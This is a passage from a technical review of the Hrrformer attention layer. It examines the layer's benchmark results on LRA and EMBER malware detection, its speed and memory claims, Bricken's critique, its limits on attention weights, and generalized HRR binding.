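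This puts the Hrrformer at a disadvantage against F-Net. On the easy version, the Hrrformer scores 80.81 with one layer and 80.77 with two, about 3 points above F-Net. In the printed table, the two-layer model is 5.6 points below F-Net. But Lee-Thorp and colleagues also ran a standard transformer alongside F-Net, which scored 80.38, so the two-layer Hrrformer is within a point of the transformer on either version.

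Switching versions changes the Hrrformer's five-task average by 1.7 to 2.0 points, which is more than the gap between the deeper model and Luna-256. The Hrrformer's exact rank therefore depends on which version the groups that didn't reply used.

### EMBER

EMBER has 600,000 labelled programs for training and 200,000 for testing, half of them malicious. Some are over 100 million bytes long. Alam and colleagues cut or padded every file to a fixed length, which they doubled from 256 bytes up to 131,072. They gave all seven models one layer, eight heads and a width of 256, and trained each model for 10 epochs, stopping any that ran out of memory or needed more than 10,000 seconds per epoch. This comparison adds Performer, which approximates softmax attention with random features, and Linformer, which projects the keys and values down to a fixed number.

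| Bytes | Hrrformer | Transformer | H-Transformer-1D | Luna-256 | Performer | Linformer | F-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 78.06 | 74.87 | 59.59 | 70.21 | 78.00 | **79.52** | 76.42 |
| 512 | 83.95 | 84.27 | 78.17 | 74.80 | **87.74** | 86.41 | 80.25 |
| 1,024 | 88.07 | 86.74 | 85.45 | 77.01 | **88.91** | 88.73 | 80.87 |
| 2,048 | 89.22 | 87.76 | 87.80 | 80.06 | **89.77** | 88.25 | 84.34 |
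| 4,096 | **90.59** | 88.43 | 90.14 | 79.18 | 89.06 | 86.57 | 83.55 |
| 8,192 | **90.89** | – | 88.90 | 83.76 | 89.88 | 86.53 | 86.36 |
| 16,384 | **91.03** | – | 90.48 | 83.55 | 85.68 | 86.94 | 86.00 |
| 32,768 | **90.65** | – | – | – | – | 85.70 | 86.29 |
| 65,536 | **90.13** | – | – | – | – | 83.75 | 86.45 |
| 131,072 | **89.46** | – | – | – | – | – | 86.40 |

Performer leads from 512 to 2,048 bytes and the Hrrformer from 4,096 on. The Hrrformer's accuracy peaks at 91.03% with 16,384 bytes, though HGConv, a later convolutional model, scores higher. From 4,096 to 16,384 bytes, the Hrrformer leads its best rival by 0.45 to 1.01 points. With 200,000 test files, sampling error is less than a tenth of a point, but variation between training runs may be larger. H-Transformer-1D's accuracy, for example, goes from 90.14% to 88.90% and back up to 90.48% as the length doubles twice. I would therefore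 call the Hrrformer level with the best rivals up to 16,384 bytes. Beyond that it has a clear lead of 3 to 4 points, but only Linformer and F-Net remain for comparison, and only F-Net at the greatest length.

The competing models were dropped because of their computing requirements rather than their accuracy. According to the paper's text, H-Transformer-1D and Luna-256 exceeded the time limit at 16,384 bytes, but the results include accuracies for both at that length, with times of 6,336 and 5,133 seconds. They presumably exceeded the limit at 32,768 bytes.

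The standard transformer ran out of memory above 4,096 bytes, while its accuracy was still rising, so nobody knows how accurate softmax attention would have been on longer files. An implementation like FlashAttention would have avoided the memory problem. The implementation used would soon have reached the 10,000-second time limit even with enough memory. It took 2,305 seconds at 4,096 bytes, and if its time quadrupled with each doubling of length, it would have passed the limit shortly after 8,192 bytes.

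#### The decline after 16,384 bytes

The Hrrformer is 1.57 points less accurate with 131,072 bytes of input than with 16,384, even though it receives eight times as much of a long file. Crosstalk could be the reason, since each head then adds eight times as many pairs into a superposition of only 32 numbers. The training set-up could also be responsible, because Alam and colleagues halved the batch, the number of files per training step, each time they doubled the length. The batch fell from 256 files to 4 at 16,384 bytes and to a single file at 65,536, while the listed initial learning rate stayed the same. F-Net's accuracy did not decline with the same small batches, which makes crosstalk a little more plausible, though small batches can affect some models more than others.

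If crosstalk is to blame, it does surprisingly little damage. By the rough calculation for random vectors given earlier, an exact match among 131,072 pairs has an expected cosine similarity of 0.003, while the similarity between unrelated vectors of width 32 varies by about 0.18. A model that relied on retrieving individual values should have scored much lower than 89%, unless training had found vectors that interfere far less than random ones.

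#### Luna-256 and F-Net on malware

Luna-256 has the best average on LRA, but on EMBER it trails most of the models and scores more than 7 points below the Hrrformer at nearly every length where both have results. Alam and colleagues suspect that Luna-256 compresses the sequence too aggressively for a task that needs complex reasoning over time. By that explanation, the Hrrformer should do worse, because each of its heads packs the sequence into one vector, while Luna-256 uses 256. The Hrrformer may avoid this problem because only the scores pass through the compressed store, and its output consists of the original values, rescaled.

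They also take the Hrrformer's advantage over F-Net as a sign that rebuilding the logic of attention helps more than mixing positions alone. EMBER is better evidence for this than LRA, because the two models had the same depth, width and training there, and the Hrrformer scored higher at every length, by 7 points at 4,096 bytes. But F-Net's mixing has no learned parameters and combines positions in the same way for every file. A layer that learned to scale each position by its content would differ from F-Net in both respects without matching queries to keys, so the Hrrformer's advantage may not come from that matching.

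### The 28-fold and 280-fold speed claims

For the main speed test, Alam and colleagues trained models on the Text task with 4,000 characters per review, four reviews at a time, on one GPU with 32 gigabytes of memory. The results for the most relevant models follow.

| Model | Layers | Reviews per second | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 6 | 10.7 | 22,135 |
| Luna-256 | 6 | 23.7 | 3,185 |
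| H-Transformer-1D | 6 | 32.0 | 1,838 |
| Performer | 6 | 75.2 | 1,952 |
| Linformer | 6 | 77.5 | 1,868 |
| Local Attention | 6 | 93.5 | 2,801 |
| Hrrformer | 6 | 246.5 | 934 |
| Hrrformer | 1 | 683.8 | 664 |

The headline 28-fold speedup compares a one-layer Hrrformer with the six-layer Luna-256. With six layers each, the Hrrformer is about 10 times as fast. Luna-256 stands out for its accuracy but is the second-slowest rival in this table, although the paper's introduction says the comparison is with the best earlier method for each measure. At equal depth, the Hrrformer is 3.3 times as fast as Performer and 2.6 times as fast as Local Attention, in which positions attend only within a block of neighbours.

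Defending the 28-fold figure would need a one-layer Luna-256 for comparison, and the LRA results don't include one. The argument for the figure is that users care about how long a model takes to reach a given accuracy. On Text, the one-layer Hrrformer scores 66.50 against Luna's 65.78, and if one layer is enough, the other five are unnecessary.

The models in the speed test were also much smaller than those in the accuracy test. They had a width of 32, while the Hrrformer that produced the Text scores had a width of 512. All these models use learned matrices, which take 256 times as many multiplications per position at the larger width. The computation that differs between attention methods then makes up a smaller share of the total, so the speed ratios between models whose computation grows linearly with sequence length should shrink.

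The EMBER timings are a useful check because every model had one layer and a width of 256. At 4,096 bytes, close to the length in the Text test, Luna-256 took 2.8 times as long as the Hrrformer, Performer 1.8 times and Linformer 1.09 times. At 16,384 bytes, Luna-256 took 4.5 times as long and Performer 2.1 times, while Linformer's ratio was still 1.09. F-Net was faster than the Hrrformer up to 32,768 bytes and slightly slower at longer lengths. The speed test on Text did not include F-Net, although Lee-Thorp and colleagues had already found it faster than Performer on GPUs at every length they tried.

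Luna's poor results may come partly from the implementation. In the Hrrformer paper's test, Luna-256 trains 2.2 times as fast as the standard transformer. Ma and colleagues found it 4.9 times as fast on the same task at about the same length, though with different settings.

The claim that the Hrrformer trains up to 280 times faster comes from multiplying a speed ratio of 28 by a tenfold difference in epochs. But the 28 was measured on the Text task, where Luna trained for only about 1.3 times as many epochs if it followed the original benchmark, as Ma and colleagues indicate. The combined speedup on Text is then about 37 for a one-layer Hrrformer against a six-layer Luna, and about 13 at equal depth. In the workshop version, Alam and colleagues had claimed a 370-fold speedup, based on a speed ratio of 37 measured on reviews of 1,000 characters. With a six-layer Hrrformer, the speed ratio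 in that test was 7.8.

Alam and colleagues also timed predictions by trained models. With six layers, the Hrrformer classified 749 reviews per second, Linformer 281 and the transformer 31. They add that the Hrrformer is five times faster than the transformer even when it processes 2 reviews at a time and the transformer processes 32. Both models supposedly have one layer in this comparison, but the transformer takes 814 seconds, the same time as the six-layer transformer in the other test. One of the labels is probably wrong, and the fivefold figure may again compare a one-layer Hrrformer with a six-layer transformer.

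### Memory

The memory claims have the same flaw as the speed claims. The one-layer Hrrformer uses 79% less memory than the six-layer Luna-256, and with six layers it uses 71% less. H-Transformer-1D uses the least memory of the earlier models, at 1,838 megabytes, and the Hrrformer halves that at equal depth. This is a solid gain, though it was again measured at a width of 32.

The Hrrformer saves the most memory when compared with the standard transformer, which used 24 times as much as the six-layer Hrrformer. Most of the standard transformer's memory holds the table of attention scores. FlashAttention avoids storing that table, but there appears to be no published comparison of the Hrrformer with a transformer that uses FlashAttention.

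### Less overfitting or less capacity

On the Image task, most models do far better on the pictures they trained on than on new ones. Tay and colleagues tried to close this gap with many forms of regularisation, but did not succeed. The Hrrformer's gap is much smaller.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linformer | 97.23 | 38.56 | 58.67 |
| Performer | 73.90 | 42.77 | 31.13 |
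| Transformer | 69.45 | 42.44 | 27.01 |
| Local Attention | 63.19 | 41.46 | 21.73 |
| Hrrformer | 57.28 | 50.45 | 6.83 |

Alam and colleagues read this as less overfitting. Their case is good as far as the test score goes: a gap can be small because a model is bad at everything, but the Hrrformer has the highest test accuracy of the 12 models for which they had both figures. (Luna-256, H-Transformer-1D and F-Net are not among them.)

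The Hrrformer also has the lowest training accuracy of the 12. It gets 43% of its training pictures wrong, which suggests that it has less capacity to fit the data. This would not be surprising, because its layer computes one weight per position where softmax attention computes a row of them. Both readings could be true, since a layer that can't memorise the training set may be pushed towards features that work on new pictures. That would help with a small dataset and might hurt with a large one.

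The difference in training time complicates both readings. The baselines had 200 epochs to memorise the images and the Hrrformer had 20, and the gap normally widens as training goes on. The paper doesn't include a 200-epoch run of the Hrrformer or a 20-epoch run of a transformer, either of which would separate the effect of the layer from that of early stopping.

Alam and his co-authors also looked at what the layer learns on this task by arranging the 1,024 weights that each head assigns to a picture in a 32 by 32 square. The outlines of aeroplanes, frogs and horses appear, and they infer that a single layer has learned the two-dimensional structure of the image from a one-dimensional sequence. I don't think this follows. Any quantity that depends on a pixel's brightness will look like the picture when arranged this way. They point out that one head responds to different brightness levels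 in a dog and a frog, so the weights do depend on more than the pixel itself. This is evidence that the layer is sensitive to context, which the shared superposition would produce, but not that it has learned which pixels are neighbours.

### Independent checks

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a re-run of the LRA or EMBER experiments, although the code has been public since the paper came out. There also seems to be no ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a model to find out what it contributes. The most informative ablation would be to give every position the same weight and retrain the model with everything else unchanged. If the scores stayed the same, the binding and unbinding would be doing nothing useful on these tasks.

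Other models' LRA scores have changed when different researchers ran them. *PoNet* (2021), a paper on mixing positions by pooling, reports 53.10 for its own PyTorch version of F-Net, 2.2 points below the original. The standard transformer scored 1.4 points higher than its original result when Lee-Thorp and colleagues re-ran it, and 4.9 points higher when Ma and colleagues did. The Hrrformer leads the better of those two re-runs by 1.6 points.

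## The objection that the Hrrformer is not attention

Trenton Bricken (2022), in *HRRs Can't Recast Self Attention*, objected that the Hrrformer gives every position the same attention weights, and that correcting this would remove its speed advantage. He published this blog post in November, three months after Alam and colleagues presented the first version of the model at a workshop. He wanted to see vector symbolic architectures, the family of methods that includes HRRs, used in deep learning, but he thought the Hrrformer paper represented them poorly. His description of the layer doesn't match the published equations, but his main conclusion is still close to the truth, for a different reason.

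### Bricken's argument

In Bricken's description, the layer adds up the bound pairs to form the superposition β, as the published layer does. It then also adds up all the queries and unbinds β with the total:

z = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_T)† ⊛ β

Next, it compares z with every value by cosine similarity. The score for position i is then roughly

kᵢ · (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_T) + noise

In softmax attention, the weights for a position depend on that position's query alone. In the Hrrformer, every query in the sequence contributes to every score, so the weights are the same for all positions. A model that predicts the next word would therefore weight the text the same way at the fifth word as at the five-hundredth.

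Bricken considered two repairs. The first adds the queries and the key-value pairs step by step, as a language model must if it can't use later tokens. Each step then compares a new z with all the values, so the arithmetic grows as T²H. The second keeps the queries separate and compares each unbound vector with every value, which also takes T²H. He found this one especially pointless because the layer would bind all the keys and values together, then unbind them to get a noisy version of dot products that ordinary attention computes directly with less computation.

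He was surprised that such a layer did better than the baselines on what he called "idiosyncratic benchmarks", and suspected an error in the implementation. In a footnote, he specified that his concern was incorrect masking. He also asked readers to tell him if he had missed something.

### What the papers and the code compute

If he was reading the workshop paper, he had missed that unbinding the single vector β with the queries gives a T × H array, with one retrieved vector per position. Adding up the queries first would have given only one vector. The 2023 paper defines v̂ₜ separately for each query qₜ, and the code does the same.

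He may have read another version. An undated abstract by Alam and colleagues on the website of EleutherAI, one author's research group, combines the workshop paper's 370-fold speed claim with wording from the 2023 paper. This suggests there was a draft between the two papers, which could have described the queries differently.

He also makes a small algebra error when he expands the inverse of the summed queries as a sum of inverses. This works for Plate's approximate inverse, which only reorders the entries, but not for the exact inverse that the Hrrformer uses, just as 1/(2 + 4) is not 1/2 + 1/4.

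| Bricken's point | Does it hold for the published layer? |
|---|---|
| The layer adds up the queries | No, it unbinds β with each query separately |
| All positions get the same weights | Partly: each head has one set of T weights for the whole sequence, and position t uses only the t-th |
| Separate queries bring back the quadratic cost | Only if the layer compares each unbound vector with every value, and it compares it with one |
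| With that repair, the layer is slower and noisier than softmax attention | Yes |
| Incorrect masking may explain the results | Unlikely, because the tasks do not need a causal mask |

Bricken left out another way to give each position its own result, outputting v̂ₜ itself. This takes linear time and does carry content between positions, but Alam and colleagues did no better than chance with it.

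### The diagonal of a larger table

The published layer stays linear in sequence length because it skips most of the comparisons that attention would need. The analysis from here through the discussion of the limit on the weights follows from the equations in the 2023 paper. Except where a source is named, its conclusions are not published findings, and no experiment appears to have tested them.

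A T × T table of cosine similarities between each v̂ₜ, the vector retrieved by query t, and each vᵢ, the value at position i, would show in row t which value v̂ₜ matches. The Hrrformer computes only the diagonal of this table, where i = t, so if v̂ₜ resembles a value at another position, the layer cannot identify which one.

For the two-token example, where both queries equal the second key, the full table is small enough to write out:

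| | Similarity to v₁ | Similarity to v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Unbound vector at position 1 | **0.47** | 0.71 |
| Unbound vector at position 2 | 0.47 | **0.71** |

The Hrrformer computes only the two numbers in bold. Bricken's second repair would apply a softmax to each row and output a blend of the values. Both positions would then receive 0.44v₁ + 0.56v₂ = (1, 1.12, −0.12, 0.88). This is close to the (1, 1.24, −0.24, 0.76) that softmax attention gives, so the repair recovers attention here. But for a 131,072-byte file, it needs 17 billion similarities per head, as many as the dot products in softmax attention, plus the binding and unbinding.

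The layer uses only the diagonal, so its output at position t is wₜvₜ, that position's own value times one number. Information from the rest of the sequence can reach position t only through wₜ, because the other parts of a transformer, apart from the pooling at the end, work on each position separately. A softmax attention head instead gives each position a blend of values with H' entries. The next table compares the two for the layer sizes that Alam and colleagues list for their multi-layer models and for EMBER.

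| Task | Width | Heads | Layers | Numbers each position receives, Hrrformer | Same, with softmax attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 512 | 8 | 6 | 48 | 3,072 |
| Text | 512 | 8 | 6 | 48 | 3,072 |
| Retrieval | 128 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 512 |
| Image | 256 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 768 |
| Pathfinder | 1,024 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 2,048 |
| EMBER | 256 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 256 |

A single number can still be informative. Suppose the query at position t matches the key at position t − 1, which the position vectors make possible. Ignoring the noise, v̂ₜ is then the previous value, and the score measures how similar it is to vₜ. The layer could use this score to detect a repeated byte, for example. Identifying which of 256 possible bytes came before would require at least eight reliable binary results, and therefore all eight heads of the malware model.

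### What makes a score large

The score aₜ is the dot product of vₜ and v̂ₜ, divided by the lengths of both. With the approximate inverse, the earlier expansion of v̂ₜ splits this dot product into a term for the position's own pair, a term for each of the others, and the noise from the shifted copies:

vₜ · v̂ₜ = (qₜ · kₜ)|vₜ|² + Σ_{i≠t} (qₜ · kᵢ)(vᵢ · vₜ) + shifted copies

The score for position t is high if its query matches its own key or the keys of other positions whose values resemble its own. Matching a position with a very different value adds nothing to the dot product but makes v̂ₜ longer, which lowers the score. In softmax attention, that position could be the most useful one, since it holds content that position t lacks.

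The shifted copies can outweigh the other two terms. At position 1 in the two-token example, the query is orthogonal to its own key and v₁ is orthogonal to v₂, so the first two terms are zero. The whole similarity of 0.47 comes from the shifted copies.

The second term in the formula also makes the score sensitive to repetition. Suppose a file contains only three different bytes, which occur 60, 30 and 10 times. Each byte has its own random key and value, which stay the same wherever it occurs. The keys have Fourier magnitudes of 1, the values are equally long, and each query equals its key. A byte that occurs m times then retrieves m copies of its own value. Without noise, its score is m divided by the square root of 60² + 30² + 10², which gives 0.88, 0.44 and 0.15 for the three bytes. Each occurrence of the most common byte gets about twice the weight of each occurrence of the rarest. If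 the learned matrices make each query the negative of its key, all the scores change sign and the rarest byte gets the largest weight. A layer like this could learn to emphasise common or unusual content without looking up anything at a particular position, which may be useful for classifying files.

### The limit on the weights

Because cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, no weight in a Hrrformer head can exceed another by more than a factor of e² ≈ 7.4. A weight is largest when its own score is 1 and all the others are −1:

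largest possible weight = e² / (e² + T − 1)

In the Image task, which has 1,024 pixels, a head can give at most about 0.7% of its weight to one pixel, compared with an average of 0.1%. A head can give more than half its weight to one position only in sequences of eight or fewer positions.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proved a more general limit. If the largest and smallest of n scores differ by δ, no softmax weight can exceed e^δ/n. To give one position half the weight, its score must exceed the others by about 6.9 at 1,024 positions and 11.8 at 131,072. The gap needed to keep attention focused grows with the logarithm of the length, as *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) also shows.

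Ordinary attention can learn such gaps because its scores are dot products. Multiplying the queries and keys by a factor c multiplies every score by c², and *Sessa* (2026) includes a proof that this can make the weights as sharp as desired. The same scaling doesn't sharpen the weights in the Hrrformer. Longer keys only lengthen β, and longer queries only shorten v̂ₜ because of the exact inverse. Neither change affects the cosine similarity.

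In practice, softmax attention is not always sharp. Veličković and colleagues measured the score gap δ in the attention heads of two of Google's Gemma language models on about 4,000 tokens of program code. In the smaller model, δ averaged 5.69 and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78, so every head had a wider gap than the Hrrformer allows. At the average gap, one token can receive at most about 7% of the weight, while at the largest gap it can receive over 99%. Some heads in the larger model had gaps as small as 0.09. Veličković and colleagues also proved that any softmax transformer with a finite vocabulary must spread its weights out if the input becomes long enough. However, a softmax head can learn its gap during training, whereas the Hrrformer's limit is fixed at 2.

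The obvious remedy is to multiply the cosines by a learnable factor, as designers of ordinary attention layers have done for the same reason. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (2020) replaced the dot products between queries and keys with cosines, and noted that the differences were then too small for a softmax to ignore irrelevant words. It therefore added a learnable scale whose starting value depends on the length of the training sequences. *Complex-valued Phase-Coherent Transformers* (2026) reports a stronger effect in attention with complex numbers, where the model rose above chance on four tasks only with both cosine scores and a larger scale.

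The noise may explain why this remedy made no meaningful difference when Alam and colleagues tried it. The rough calculation for random vectors gives an exact match among 1,024 pairs an expected similarity of 0.03. Giving that match half the total weight would require multiplying the similarities by about 220. In a head of width 64, this would also increase the standard deviation of the crosstalk from 0.125 to about 28, so the largest weight would usually go to a position where the noise happened to be high.

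But even without noise, a sharper softmax would not make the layer select as attention does. In softmax attention, a query at position t that puts all its weight on position 50 brings v₅₀ to position t. With the same weights, the Hrrformer layer leaves v₅₀ at position 50 and outputs zero at every other position.

### The claim to the same logic

Alam and colleagues do not cite Bricken's post in their 2023 paper, but they answer part of his objection by claiming only that the Hrrformer follows the same logic as attention, not that it is mathematically equivalent. The earlier workshop paper claimed the same logical goals as attention without this qualification. It also described the strategy as returning a weighted *sum* of values, although its equations don't add the values up.

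If the logic of attention is that interactions between queries and keys determine the weights, the Hrrformer follows it, because each v̂ₜ depends on how one query interacts with all the keys.

However, attention also moves content between positions. A pronoun's position, for instance, can receive information about the noun it refers to. The Hrrformer gives this up to keep its values clean, so "the same logic" seems too strong a description. "Gate" would be a more accurate term for the layer, since it scales each position's content according to a summary of the whole sequence. Bricken was therefore right that the layer is not a recasting of attention, though not because it adds up the queries.

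### Why the layer suits classification

Every task on which Alam and colleagues tested the Hrrformer asks for one label per input. After the last layer, the network averages the vectors of all positions and passes the average to a small classifier. If one ignores the steps between the attention layer and the average, each head contributes

(1/T) Σₜ wₜvₜ

This is a weighted average of the values, divided by T. A softmax attention head with a single query for the whole sequence would produce the same kind of average. Bricken's complaint that all positions share one set of weights matters much less here, because the classifier needs only one summary. Content also doesn't have to move between positions, because the pooling step collects it from all of them.

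The limit on the weights is also less harmful. If 100 of the 4,000 characters in a film review reveal the reviewer's opinion, equal weights give them 2.5% of the total. The Hrrformer can give them up to 16%, even though no single character can have more than 0.18%. A later layer could increase their share further by taking the average from a head that favours the 100 characters and subtracting the average from a head with nearly equal weights, so that most of the other characters cancel out.

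Alam and colleagues keep the standard transformer design apart from the attention layer itself, so each block still adds the layer's output to its input. This gives each position a path around the layer, and even a position with a tiny weight contributes its original vector to the final average. This path may dominate. With 4,000 positions, the weights average 1/4,000, so at the start of training the layer's output is likely to be thousands of times shorter than the vector it is added to. Training would have to enlarge the learned matrices considerably before the weights had much influence.

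In the one-layer malware model, each byte therefore contributes a vector that depends on the byte, its place in the file, and eight numbers from the attention heads. The classifier receives the average of these vectors. Without the eight numbers, the model could count which bytes occur at which places but could not relate one byte to another until after the averaging. Such counts could account for much of the model's 91% accuracy on EMBER, and the published results don't separate their contribution from that of the eight numbers.

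### Masking and text generation

The lack of a causal mask can't have inflated the Hrrformer's scores on the benchmarks where it did well, because these are classification tasks. The label is not in the sequence, and a model may use the whole sequence at every position. Bricken wrote his critique as if the model were predicting the next token. In that task, each position must not receive information from later ones, and a mistake in the mask could let the model read the answer from its input.

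The padding mask is faulty because, as described earlier, padding can enter β before the mask takes effect. This would normally add noise. It might also reveal the length of the original file or review, but length is a legitimate clue that a classifier could find in other ways. The masking fault is therefore an unlikely explanation for the results, though only an independent re-run could rule out other implementation errors.

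A version for text generation would need two changes to the published layer. It would add each bound pair to the superposition as it goes along, and it would divide each weight by a running total in place of the total over the whole sequence:

βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + kₜ ⊛ vₜ

Zₜ = Zₜ₋₁ + exp(aₜ)

wₜ = exp(aₜ) / Zₜ

Here aₜ is the similarity between vₜ and the vector unbound from βₜ. Each step takes the same amount of work, so the total stays linear in T. While generating text, a head would need to keep only βₜ and Zₜ, regardless of the text's length. Bricken's step-by-step repair is quadratic because it compares each new result with all the values, whereas this version, like the published layer, compares it with only one. The weights would shrink roughly as 1/t, so a practical design would probably multiply them by t to keep early and late words on the same scale.

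It is harder to see how such a model could predict text. Suppose a story mentions a Mr Kowalski, and a few pages later the text reaches "Kow". A softmax transformer can find the earlier "Kow" and copy the letter that followed it. In the causal Hrrformer, the position of the "w" outputs scaled versions of its own content, and with six layers of eight heads it receives only 48 numbers from all the earlier text. Those numbers could identify the next letter in principle, since a real number can encode a lot of information, but the network would have to learn a code that can still be read despite the crosstalk. Average pooling would not help, because the prediction comes from the last position alone. Alam and colleagues report no experiments on text generation.

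### Reading the weight maps

Having only one set of weights per head makes the layer easier to inspect. The three-layer model that Alam and colleagues trained on the Image task has four heads per layer, so 12 maps, each 32 by 32, show every attention weight it uses for a given picture. A softmax transformer of the same shape has a separate map for each of the 1,024 queries in every head, or 12,288 maps in total.

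To compare the two, the Hrrformer paper averages each of the transformer's 1,024 × 1,024 tables into a single map, and reports that the structure is less obvious than in the Hrrformer's maps. According to the caption, the average is over the keys. But each query's weights add up to 1 after the softmax, so averaging them over the keys would give 1/1,024 for every query and a blank map. The paper presumably averaged over the queries, or used the scores from before the softmax.

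Averaging the transformer's attention maps over all queries hides the differences between queries that make softmax attention useful. If pixels on the left of a picture attend to its right half and pixels on the right attend to its left half, each query has a clear pattern but the average is flat. Showing the transformer's maps for a few individual pixels would have been a fairer comparison. The published pictures show that the Hrrformer's weights are easier to display, but not that it has learned more about the image.

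The maps also have a different meaning from those of a transformer. A bright pixel in a transformer's map is one from which a particular query takes much of its content, while a bright pixel in a Hrrformer map is one whose own value the layer scales down less than the others. Plotting software can exaggerate the contrast, because it often stretches the colours to cover the range of the weights. The brightest pixel can have at most 7.4 times the weight of the darkest. If the vectors were random, this ratio would be only about 2.2, because the scores of 1,024 pixels in a head of width 64 would mostly lie between −0.4 and 0.4. A dark pixel may still matter to the classification, because its original vector reaches the final average through the path around the layer.

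## The case for a richer binding operation: generalized HRR

Yeung and colleagues argue that HRR and its relatives cannot implement attention because their binding operations discard too much of the two vectors they combine. They propose a binding operation based on matrices, which they say keeps enough, and call the result generalized HRR (GHRR). Plate had already identified matrix multiplication as a way to make binding depend on order, but Yeung and colleagues also claim that GHRR binding can do what an attention head does. The first version of their paper, in 2024, dealt only with storing structures, and a later version added the attention layer and a test on language.

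### Matrices in place of numbers

Each entry of a Fourier HRR vector is in effect an angle, and binding adds the angles. GHRR replaces each entry with a unitary m × m matrix of complex numbers, so a GHRR vector consists of D matrices. Unitary means that multiplying by the matrix preserves lengths and that its inverse is its conjugate transpose, written †. The conjugate transpose swaps rows with columns and reverses the sign of every imaginary part.

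The operations carry over directly:

- Binding multiplies the two matrices in each component: (A * B)ⱼ = AⱼBⱼ.
- Superposition adds them.
- The similarity of two vectors is the real part of Σⱼ tr(AⱼBⱼ†), divided by mD. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A vector of unitary matrices has similarity 1 with itself, and two random ones score close to 0.

When m = 1, all of this reduces to Fourier HRR.

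GHRR encodes an item x by building each component as a product WΛ(x). The matrix Λ(x) is diagonal and holds m complex numbers of magnitude 1, whose angles depend on x. The matrix W is unitary, either random or learned, and is the same for every item.

Matrix multiplication depends on order, so GHRR binding does too. For example, if A swaps two coordinates and B reverses the sign of the second, then

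A = [0 1; 1 0],  B = [1 0; 0 −1],  AB = [0 −1; 1 0],  BA = [0 1; −1 0]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The two products are exact opposites, with a similarity of −1. The effect depends on W. Yeung and colleagues measured how much of the weight of W lies on its diagonal, and found that the more diagonal the matrices are, the closer A * B comes to B * A. With a fully diagonal W, GHRR is commutative again.

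### How much of the outer product survives

Plate described binding as a compressed outer product, and Yeung and colleagues use this description to compare binding methods. If two items have four angles each, their outer product is a 4 × 4 table with one product for every pair of entries. The methods differ in how much of this table they keep.

| Method | D | m | Part of the table | Products kept |
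|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier HRR | 4 | 1 | Diagonal | 4 |
| GHRR | 2 | 2 | Two 2 × 2 blocks on the diagonal | 8 |
| Tensor product | 1 | 4 | Whole table | 16 |

In GHRR, each entry of the bound matrix is a weighted sum of several products in a block, with weights from the two W matrices. Yeung and colleagues show that one can recover every product in the block from these sums if the second W has no zero entries.

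The extra products preserve more information about the two items. If Fourier HRR binds an angle of 30° to one of 40°, it keeps only their sum, 70°, which could also have come from 10° and 60°. If a GHRR block binds the angles (30°, 50°) to (40°, 10°), it keeps the four sums 70°, 40°, 90° and 60°. These show that the angles in the first pair differ by 20° and those in the second by 30°. That leaves one unknown angle for the whole block, whereas Fourier HRR leaves one for every entry.

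This is the strongest argument for richer binding, but richer binding also needs more storage. Binding four angles to four others gives 4 numbers in Fourier HRR, 8 in this GHRR example and 16 in a tensor product. A fair test of the operation has to hold the total, Dm², fixed. Yeung and colleagues do this in their storage experiments, and most of the remaining advantage comes from order.

### What commutativity costs

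Commutative binding runs into trouble with nested structures. Yeung and colleagues encoded a dictionary whose entries are themselves dictionaries, with the same two keys at both levels:

K₁ * (K₁ * V₁ + K₂ * V₂) + K₂ * (K₁ * V₃ + K₂ * V₄)

In Fourier HRR, K₁ * K₂ equals K₂ * K₁, so V₂ and V₃ are bound to the same product, and a query for either value returns a blend of both. GHRR with m = 3 kept the two values separate.

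Fourier HRR usually gets around commutativity by shuffling the entries of each inner dictionary with a fixed permutation before binding. In a test with trees of increasing depth and a total dimension of 600, the permutation kept retrieval perfect to greater depths than GHRR alone, but accuracy then dropped sharply. GHRR began to make errors earlier but degraded more gradually. The advantage of GHRR's matrices is that W can be learned, which makes it a kind of adjustable permutation.

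The capacity experiment shows the same effect quantitatively. Yeung and colleagues generated a set of products, each binding one to four random vectors, and split the set in half. They summed each half and checked whether every product in the first half was more similar to its own sum than to the other. Capacity is the size of the largest half that passes this test. The total dimension was 900, and the figures are means and standard deviations over 20 trials.

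| Vectors in each product | m = 1 (Fourier HRR) | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 272 ± 34 | 279 ± 52 | 278 ± 45 | 277 ± 39 |
| 2 | 234 ± 34 | 255 ± 64 | 289 ± 35 | 271 ± 31 |
| 3 | 151 ± 33 | 247 ± 37 | 265 ± 52 | 266 ± 47 |
| 4 | 83 ± 20 | 234 ± 35 | 270 ± 50 | 299 ± 61 |

With a single vector, the matrix size makes no difference. With four, Fourier HRR falls to 83 while GHRR with m = 4 stays at 299. (The rise from 277 to 299 is well within the variation between trials.)

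Yeung and colleagues attribute the fall to commutativity, and counting the products supports this. They chose the number of base vectors so that about 15,000 ordered products were possible. For products of four, that means 11 vectors and 11⁴ = 14,641 orderings. In Fourier HRR, A * B * C * D equals B * A * C * D, so only 1,001 of these products are different. When two orderings of the same four vectors land in different halves, the test can't determine which half either belongs to. Once Yeung and colleagues removed such duplicates, the capacity hardly depended on m. They write that reorderings do not count as distinct in the table, but the fall to 83 makes sense only if they do, so this is probably a mistake.

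An attention layer binds two vectors, a key and a value, and for two vectors the difference is small (234 for Fourier HRR against 255 to 289 for GHRR, with standard deviations of 31 to 64). The Hrrformer also always binds a key to a value, so it rarely needs to distinguish the two. At equal size, then, GHRR does not store key-value pairs much better than Fourier HRR, and the case for it as a form of attention has to rest on the construction itself.

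### Attention within one token

Yeung and colleagues write GHRR attention as

σ(Q * K†) * V

Here Q, K and V are GHRR vectors for the query, key and value, and σ takes the real part of each matrix and applies a softmax to its rows. In a single component, this becomes

σ(W_q Λ_q Λ_k† W_k†) W_v Λ_v

They set it beside the standard formula, in which the rows of X are the tokens:

softmax(X W_q W_kᵀ Xᵀ) X W_v

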